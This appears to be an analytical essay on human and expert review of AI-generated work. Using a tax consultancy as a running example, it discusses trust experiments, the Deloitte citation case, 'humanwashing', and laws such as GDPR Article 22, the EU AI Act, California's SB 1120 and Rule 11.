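Whether the threat makes the adviser careful depends on how often clients trace mistakes back to her. Suppose that 5% of memos are faulty, and that a careful reading catches an extra 50% of the faults but costs her $20 more in time than a quick one. If clients trace one missed fault in ten back to her, each careful reading prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 traced faults on average. Self-interest alone would lead her to read carefully only if a traced fault cost her more than $8,000. If clients trace one in a hundred, the threshold is $80,000.

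Reputation is therefore a better safeguard for advice that quickly proves right or wrong than for advice that an auditor might question years later. Concern for her reputation can also lead an adviser to protect herself at the client's expense. She might reject a bold but sound reading of a tax rule because nobody will blame her for the extra tax the client pays under a cautious one.

If the firm promised to pay any penalty its advice caused, clients would have less reason to care what the reviewer might personally lose. But compensation wouldn't restore a client's reputation after a public dispute with the tax office, or a patient's health.

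### Credentials an outsider can check

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, other people's assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

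A consultancy's client who can't judge a technical argument about tax can still look up a licence in two minutes. She may also be able to check whether the adviser earns a commission. A track record would be better evidence, but advisers rarely publish one. So she may ask for a licensed specialist because a licence is easy to check, even if other evidence would be more useful for judging the review.

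This explanation has a weakness as a justification, because a licence is evidence about the person and not about what she did with the memo. Licensing bodies usually test whether someone can do the work, whereas the partner's job here is to find faults in work an AI has done.

Goldman also argues that a person's agreement adds no evidence if she would have agreed whether the other person was right or wrong. The same applies to approvals. Suppose that 5% of the consultancy's memos are faulty and careful reviewers approve 98% of the sound ones.

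| Reviewer | Chance that a memo she approves is faulty |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5% |
| Catches 70% of faults | about 1.6% |
| Catches 90% of faults | about 0.5% |

A specialist who approves everything belongs in the top row, whatever her qualifications. Her client learns nothing from her approval but may feel much safer. The firm could give clients better evidence by publishing how many planted faults its reviewers catch, preferably with an outside auditor to confirm the figures.

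### When an AI corrects the expert

Two experiments show how people judge an expert whose mistakes an AI corrects. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 online participants played students who needed a course schedule. They couldn't check the rules themselves and depended on an academic advisor. Every course was valid for some participants, while for others the advisor at first missed an invalid one.

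Depending on the group, the advisor worked without AI, asked an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Without AI, she found her own mistake by checking a rule book. The groups differed in whether participants saw a mistake and how it was discovered, but every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants then rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Without AI, the average was 84.6 if she made no mistake and 63.9 if she did. When the advisor asked the AI for a check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. A mistake tended to lower the rating least with automatic monitoring, but the differences between arrangements weren't statistically significant. Trust in the AI didn't change significantly, even though the AI had caught the mistake.

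In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and showed them a video of it. The technician made either two mistakes or none. He checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI, or had an AI monitor the scan automatically. Again, every scan succeeded in the end. The table combines both experiments, with 323 participants, and gives averages adjusted for the setting and the use of AI.

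| Rating of the expert | No mistakes | Mistakes, all corrected |
|---|---|---|
| General trust (1–100) | 79.3 | 68.2 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.81 | 5.05 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.68 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.58 |
| Willingness to use the expert again (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.63 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Among the 219 participants who saw an AI, the expert's mistakes did not significantly affect any of three measures of trust in the AI. They also did not significantly affect trust in the expert and AI as a team, although in the first experiment two of the three measures of team trust had fallen.

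Kim and colleagues conclude that people continue to hold the expert responsible even when an AI shares the work. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but the researchers measured trust, not blame. It is also reasonable to trust an expert less after seeing her make a mistake, because next time there may be no AI to catch it. Participants had less to learn about the AI because it was always right. The researchers also did not directly test whether the mistakes changed trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

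The experiments also reverse the consultancy's usual situation, in which the AI makes the mistake and the partner should catch it. They therefore can't show whether a client would credit the partner for catching it, or whom the client would blame if she missed it. But they do suggest that if the firm added a second AI to check the partner's work and told clients about each correction, her reputation would suffer even as the advice improved. She would then have a reason not to disclose the corrections.

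In the ultrasound experiment, people also judged the technician's skill partly by how the AI was involved. They rated his expertise at 5.71 with automatic monitoring, 4.99 when he asked the AI for help and 4.61 when he used the reference book, averaged across videos with and without mistakes. The rating with automatic monitoring was significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The advising experiment showed no such pattern. A few participants wrote that asking the AI looked like inexperience, while others saw it as careful.

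Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could present such consultations as routine checks. They also discuss telling patients that AI is involved without showing who started each check, but warn against hiding anything material. This advice may help careful technicians, but an organisation could also use it to make its experts look more skilled without improving their skills.

### Would an expert have saved the Deloitte report?

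In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report on automated welfare penalties for the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out that it cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

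According to press reports, the department accepted that some references were wrong but said the report's substance and recommendations still stood, so its public complaint was narrow. Rudge went further, reportedly arguing that nobody could trust the recommendations if they rested on a flawed, non-expert method that the firm hadn't disclosed.

Meeting the department's complaint didn't require a named expert. A careful assistant could have identified the nonexistent works by checking a library catalogue, and an oversight specialist would have known to check. Expertise did help Rudge, who reportedly became suspicious at once because one of the invented books was attributed to a colleague but lay outside her field. Another reader would have had to search for the book to notice the problem.

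To answer Rudge's objection, an expert would have had to do the analysis or work through it again, and the firm would have had to say where it had used AI. Adding an expert's name to the cover wouldn't have been enough. Deloitte also had a great deal of reputation to lose, yet the errors still reached the client. Either specialists read the report before delivery and missed faults that a search would have exposed, or they didn't read it and the client was relying on the firm's name in place of a review. The refund gave the department some compensation but didn't show which conclusions were sound.

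### The expert as a reassuring label

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise organisations that use a human's presence to make an AI system sound safer than it is. They based the title on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They think the phrase "human in the loop" encourages humanwashing because it suggests control but leaves out what the person sees, when she can intervene and whether her intervention changes anything.

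Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can give government agencies a loophole. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, have a person review its decisions, and blame that person when something goes wrong. The label "reviewed by an expert" could be even more effective than "reviewed by a person", since a client who wonders whether an ordinary employee understood a tax memo may not doubt that a tax specialist did.

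Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. The test is sensible, but they go too far in treating a lack of evident effect as a likely sign of humanwashing. A small firm may have an excellent reviewer but no data on her work. They also rely on other people's research and don't measure how often organisations mislead anyone. The consultancy can answer the criticism by telling clients how long its specialists spend on a memo, what they check and how many planted faults they find.

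The criticism depends on the difference between having people's acceptance and deserving it. Clients may be happy that a specialist signs every memo, without knowing that she signs sixty in ten minutes. A survey would record their acceptance, but the arrangement doesn't deserve it. A well-trained generalist with good access to the sources might protect clients better and still struggle to win their confidence.

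A useful test is whether clients would still accept the arrangement if they knew how it worked, but people also accept poor arrangements when they have no alternative. To deserve acceptance, the review must also work reasonably well, and the people it affects must have some way to challenge the result.

### Blame without control

An expert who reassures the client can also absorb the blame. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility, even if the operator had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

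The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were close to this position, since they had to explain loan refusals that they hadn't made and could rarely change. The consultancy's partner would be in it if the firm gave her one hour to review sixty memos, then blamed her for a missed exemption. The corrective-AI experiments differ because the expert did make the mistake. But if people still focus on the expert when a system shares the work, she is easy to blame even when she had no control.

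Li's argument that some tasks need a named, answerable person seems to conflict with Elish's warning. The two are compatible if the person answers only for what she could control. The partner should answer for a fault she had the time, documents and authority to catch. The firm should answer for how many memos it gave her, and the software company for a defect it knowingly concealed. An expert also has more bargaining power than most employees, because she can refuse to sign until the firm gives her what she needs, provided she won't lose her job for refusing.

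### Speaking for the people affected

Organisations can also consult an expert instead of the people a decision affects. Suppose an automated system cuts a man's welfare payment because he missed an appointment. A lawyer can confirm that the rule allows the cut, but only the man may know that he was in hospital. If the agency doesn't hear from the man, even a competent review by the lawyer may miss the hospital stay.

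Affected people contribute preferences as well as facts. A client might rather pay more tax than risk a dispute with the tax office, and the specialist couldn't learn this from tax knowledge alone. According to Li, people who disagree about what a situation means have to work it out with one another. The specialist can describe the choices and their risks, but the client should decide which risk to take.

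An organisation can't simply replace the expert with the people affected, either. The man in hospital may not know that the agency applied last year's rule. Yurrita and colleagues recommend that public agencies involve affected communities in designing human intervention and give the officials who handle cases a real chance to intervene. At the consultancy, the client could answer a few questions about her circumstances and wishes before the specialist begins, then read a plain-language draft. The specialist would still catch legal mistakes that the client couldn't.

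### If a machine can check the work

Mathematicians can now write some proofs in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, check that each step follows from the ones before it. Anyone can rerun the check, so readers no longer need an expert to catch errors in the steps, or a credential to decide whom to believe about them.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. In Lean's main mathematics library, any number divided by zero equals zero, a convention that makes proofs easier to write. A formula can therefore be provable where a reader would think it had no meaning. A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. Lean will accept a proof about all numbers that are both greater than five and less than three, and a specialist has to notice that no such numbers exist.

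Parts of tax advice could work in a similar way. A firm could write a clear rule as a formal program and have a computer confirm that the tax due follows from the rule and the client's figures. A specialist would check that the program matched the regulation once, and again whenever the regulation changed, instead of checking the same calculation in every memo. She would then be on the loop, setting the rules in advance, and clients could rely on her knowledge without waiting for her approval.

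This would help less with disputed rules, because specialists who disagree about what "business use" means would write different programs, each producing a valid result. A valid calculation also would not give the client someone to question or hold responsible. And if the program treats the warehouse's buyer as a stranger when he is the client's brother, the advice can be wrong even if every step is correct.

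## Rules that require a human reviewer, and a qualified one

The law may require a person to review a result even if a computer can check it. Some rules require a human to take part in a decision, others require a human who can oversee the AI, and a few require someone qualified in the subject.

| Rule | Whom it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A human in certain decisions about people, or one they can turn to afterwards | May 2018 |
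| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | People able to oversee high-risk AI | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician competent in the medical issue | January 2025 |
| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | A licensed therapist | August 2025 |
| Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Whoever signs a court filing, usually a lawyer | Long before generative AI |

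Few of these rules apply to the tax consultancy, because a memo advising a company is not a decision about a person, and tax advice isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the partner who signs sixty memos in ten minutes is still a good test of any such rule. A rule achieves little if it allows such quick sign-offs, or if it forbids them but inspectors couldn't detect them.

### A human in the decision

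Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruiting without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated this right as a ban in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

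The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on an exception can let software refuse loans and involve an employee only when an applicant objects, which is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. Article 22 therefore requires a human in the loop only where no exception applies, though Baum and Laux note that people widely read it as requiring one.

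Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person gives it only token approval, as when a bank employee clicks "refuse" whenever the software recommends it. The regulators expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

Courts can also look at whether the person who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in those decisions. A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers examined may have similar trouble defending itself.

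### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

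The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the two companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it because SCHUFA had calculated it.

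The judgment didn't make credit scoring unlawful. The CJEU left the German court to examine whether German law validly authorised it.

A bank employee who must approve every refusal is in the loop by the definition used here, but the score she follows can still be an automated decision. The SCHUFA test is good for identifying reviewers who sign without reading, because it depends on how far the score determines the result. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank calculates its own scores, since the case involved two separate companies.

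The CJEU didn't say how strong the influence must be. It relied on the German court's description of what banks do, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous evidence. If a bank's staff refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may be reading the files and finding that these applicants have weak finances.

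An inspector could separate the two explanations by hiding the score from staff for a random sample of the same kind of application. If staff still refuse about 970 in 1,000, they reach the same result without the score. If they refuse only 600, seeing the score adds about 370 refusals per 1,000. The ruling doesn't require this test, but a bank could use it to show that its staff decide for themselves.

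### People able to oversee the AI

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These duties apply to high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Article 26*, also as published by the Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and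 give them the support they need.

Article 14 requires human approval before anyone acts on a system's output only when the system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, a supervisor who can step in may be enough. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 by having someone supervise its automatic refusals, but still break Article 22 of the GDPR because no human took part in them.

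Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

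Some systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. Under the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a system that was on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But a private employer that installs CV-sorting software in early 2027 and keeps it without significant design changes might never have to assign an overseer under the Act.

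An employee who approves every rejection without reading the CV wouldn't clearly break either article. Article 14 obliges the provider to make good oversight possible, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to choose and support a suitable person. Neither sets a minimum reading time or detection rate. The employer might be in breach if it gives her more CVs than anyone could read, or if the system's instructions, which it must follow, call for a careful review.

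An inspector would probably start with the system's logs, which deployers must normally keep for at least six months. These might record when the reviewer approved each rejection, and sixty approvals in ten minutes would be hard to explain. But the log would look normal if she left each CV open for five minutes while doing something else.

### Competence in AI or in the subject

Article 26 doesn't define "competence", but according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), it includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes the overseer in similar terms. The abilities listed in Article 14 also mostly concern the AI system, so an oversight specialist would fit the description well.

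In some settings, though, an overseer can't do what Article 14 describes without knowing the subject. Someone overseeing software that reads X-rays can't spot an unexpected result unless she knows what to expect from an X-ray. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, likewise argue that an overseer may need knowledge of social, cultural or normative matters to assess some risks correctly, although she can be unsure or ignorant about other parts of the situation.

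On the best reading, competence always includes knowledge of the AI, and includes knowledge of the subject if the overseer couldn't recognise the risks without it. Article 26 doesn't require a degree, a licence or years of practice. A hospital might need a radiologist to oversee its software, while a trained recruiter without deep engineering expertise might be competent to oversee a system that sorts engineers' CVs.

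Official guidance on this is still to come. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The Commission already had to explain Article 14, and the Omnibus added Article 26, according to the Commission's *Article 96* page.

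The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. Lawmakers accepted that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small companies. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the requirement for competent overseers in Article 26.

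### A review that has to include fact-checking

Since August 2026, the EU has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on this exception in July.

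According to *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Jones Walker, the guidelines make fact-checking "a minimum requirement". Cursory approval, automated checks and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off, the publisher loses the exception.

If the consultancy published a briefing on a new tax for the general public, the partner's ten-minute signatures would clearly fail this test. Invented citations in an unlabelled report, like the one Deloitte wrote in Australia, would also strongly suggest to an inspector that nobody had checked the facts. A report that happened to be accurate would give the inspector much less evidence.

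The rule doesn't require a subject-matter expert, and publishers can skip the review by adding the label. The rule also doesn't cover the memos the consultancy sends privately to clients.

### Doctors and insurance refusals

California's SB 1120 is one of the clearest examples of a law that requires a subject-matter expert. It covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may decide. A dermatologist's licence might therefore not be enough for a decision about heart surgery.

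The law also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Even a well-qualified physician breaks the law if she signs a refusal without opening the file.

The explicit ban applies to decisions against the patient, so an insurer could argue that software may approve treatment by itself. But the sentence after the ban reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which casts some doubt on that reading. Letting software approve routine requests would leave clinicians more time for refusals, where an error can deprive a patient of care.

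Even before SB 1120, California allowed only a competent clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but a case from that period shows that a licence may not guarantee careful review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a system that matched diagnoses to procedures, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

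If those figures are right, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the refusals. At five minutes each, they would have spent 25,000 hours. An insurer that has to pay for those extra hours has a strong reason to let doctors sign refusals without reading them.

The case also shows that records of time spent can reveal the practice. SB 1120 requires insurers to let state regulators audit their software, which should help. Regulators would also need the clinicians' time records, because the software may work as designed even when the physician reads nothing.

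### Therapists and AI

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act restricts AI in psychotherapy more tightly. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public, and they can't let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may help with administrative work such as scheduling, and it may draft treatment plans that a licensed professional must review and approve. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

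The law requires an expert to approve AI-generated treatment plans before they are used. It doesn't allow AI to hold conversations with clients under any form of oversight. A therapist couldn't, for example, let a chatbot counsel her clients at night and read the transcripts the next morning, even if she was ready to correct its mistakes.

A therapist who approves an AI's treatment plan without reading it violates the requirement to review it. An inspector would find this hard to prove because therapy records are confidential, many therapists work alone, and a client may not know what a good plan looks like. Banned chatbots are easier to find because companies have to advertise them.

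### Lawyers and invented citations

Under Rule 11, which long predates generative AI, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule makes no exception for text that another person or an AI system wrote.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing in a passenger's injury claim against the airline. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of the cases it cited, at least six of which didn't exist. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the cases after the airline said it couldn't find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are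 accurate.

Mistakes in court filings are unusually easy to detect. An opposing lawyer wants to find them and can look up a case in minutes, and the filing has the name of the person responsible on it. Even so, lawyers have continued to file invented citations. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who do this could face contempt of court proceedings.

This check is much worse at catching other faults. If the AI cites only real cases but misses a better argument, the other side has no reason to point that out, and the client may lose without learning that her lawyer never read the filing.

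### Protecting the public or the profession

The argument for requiring a licensed expert builds on the reasons clients ask for one. A patient can't choose who reviews her insurance claim the way a client can choose her tax adviser, so the law sets a minimum standard for her. The expert may also resist an employer that profits from denying claims, although SB 1120 still allows the physician to work for the insurer.

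These laws also benefit the professions they reserve work for. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the therapy law. Their interest doesn't make either law wrong, since doctors and therapists are well placed to know how AI can harm patients. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing concluded that most research hadn't found that licensing improves quality or public safety, though it noted that quality is hard to measure.

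Requiring an expert can also limit access to care. Illinois's ban on therapy chatbots, even supervised ones, doesn't necessarily help someone who can't afford a therapist or find one with open appointments. That person may turn to a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy and that no therapist supervises. If the AI is unsafe, the ban could still prevent more harm than it causes, but measuring this would require comparing what people do with and without the ban.

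Sterz and colleagues describe a related criticism. Developers often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, and the law then makes those same experts responsible for catching the systems' mistakes. Like the charge of humanwashing, this criticism is strongest against a rule that requires only that the reviewer hold a certain job title and sign off.

Requiring an expert is easier to justify for an insurer's refusals than for its approvals, because a patient who is wrongly refused may go without treatment while she appeals. The requirement would be easier still to justify if regulators checked the quality of the reviews. California's regulators could ask an insurer how long its physicians spend on each refusal and how often they overrule the software, and could test the physicians with planted cases in which refusing care would be wrong.
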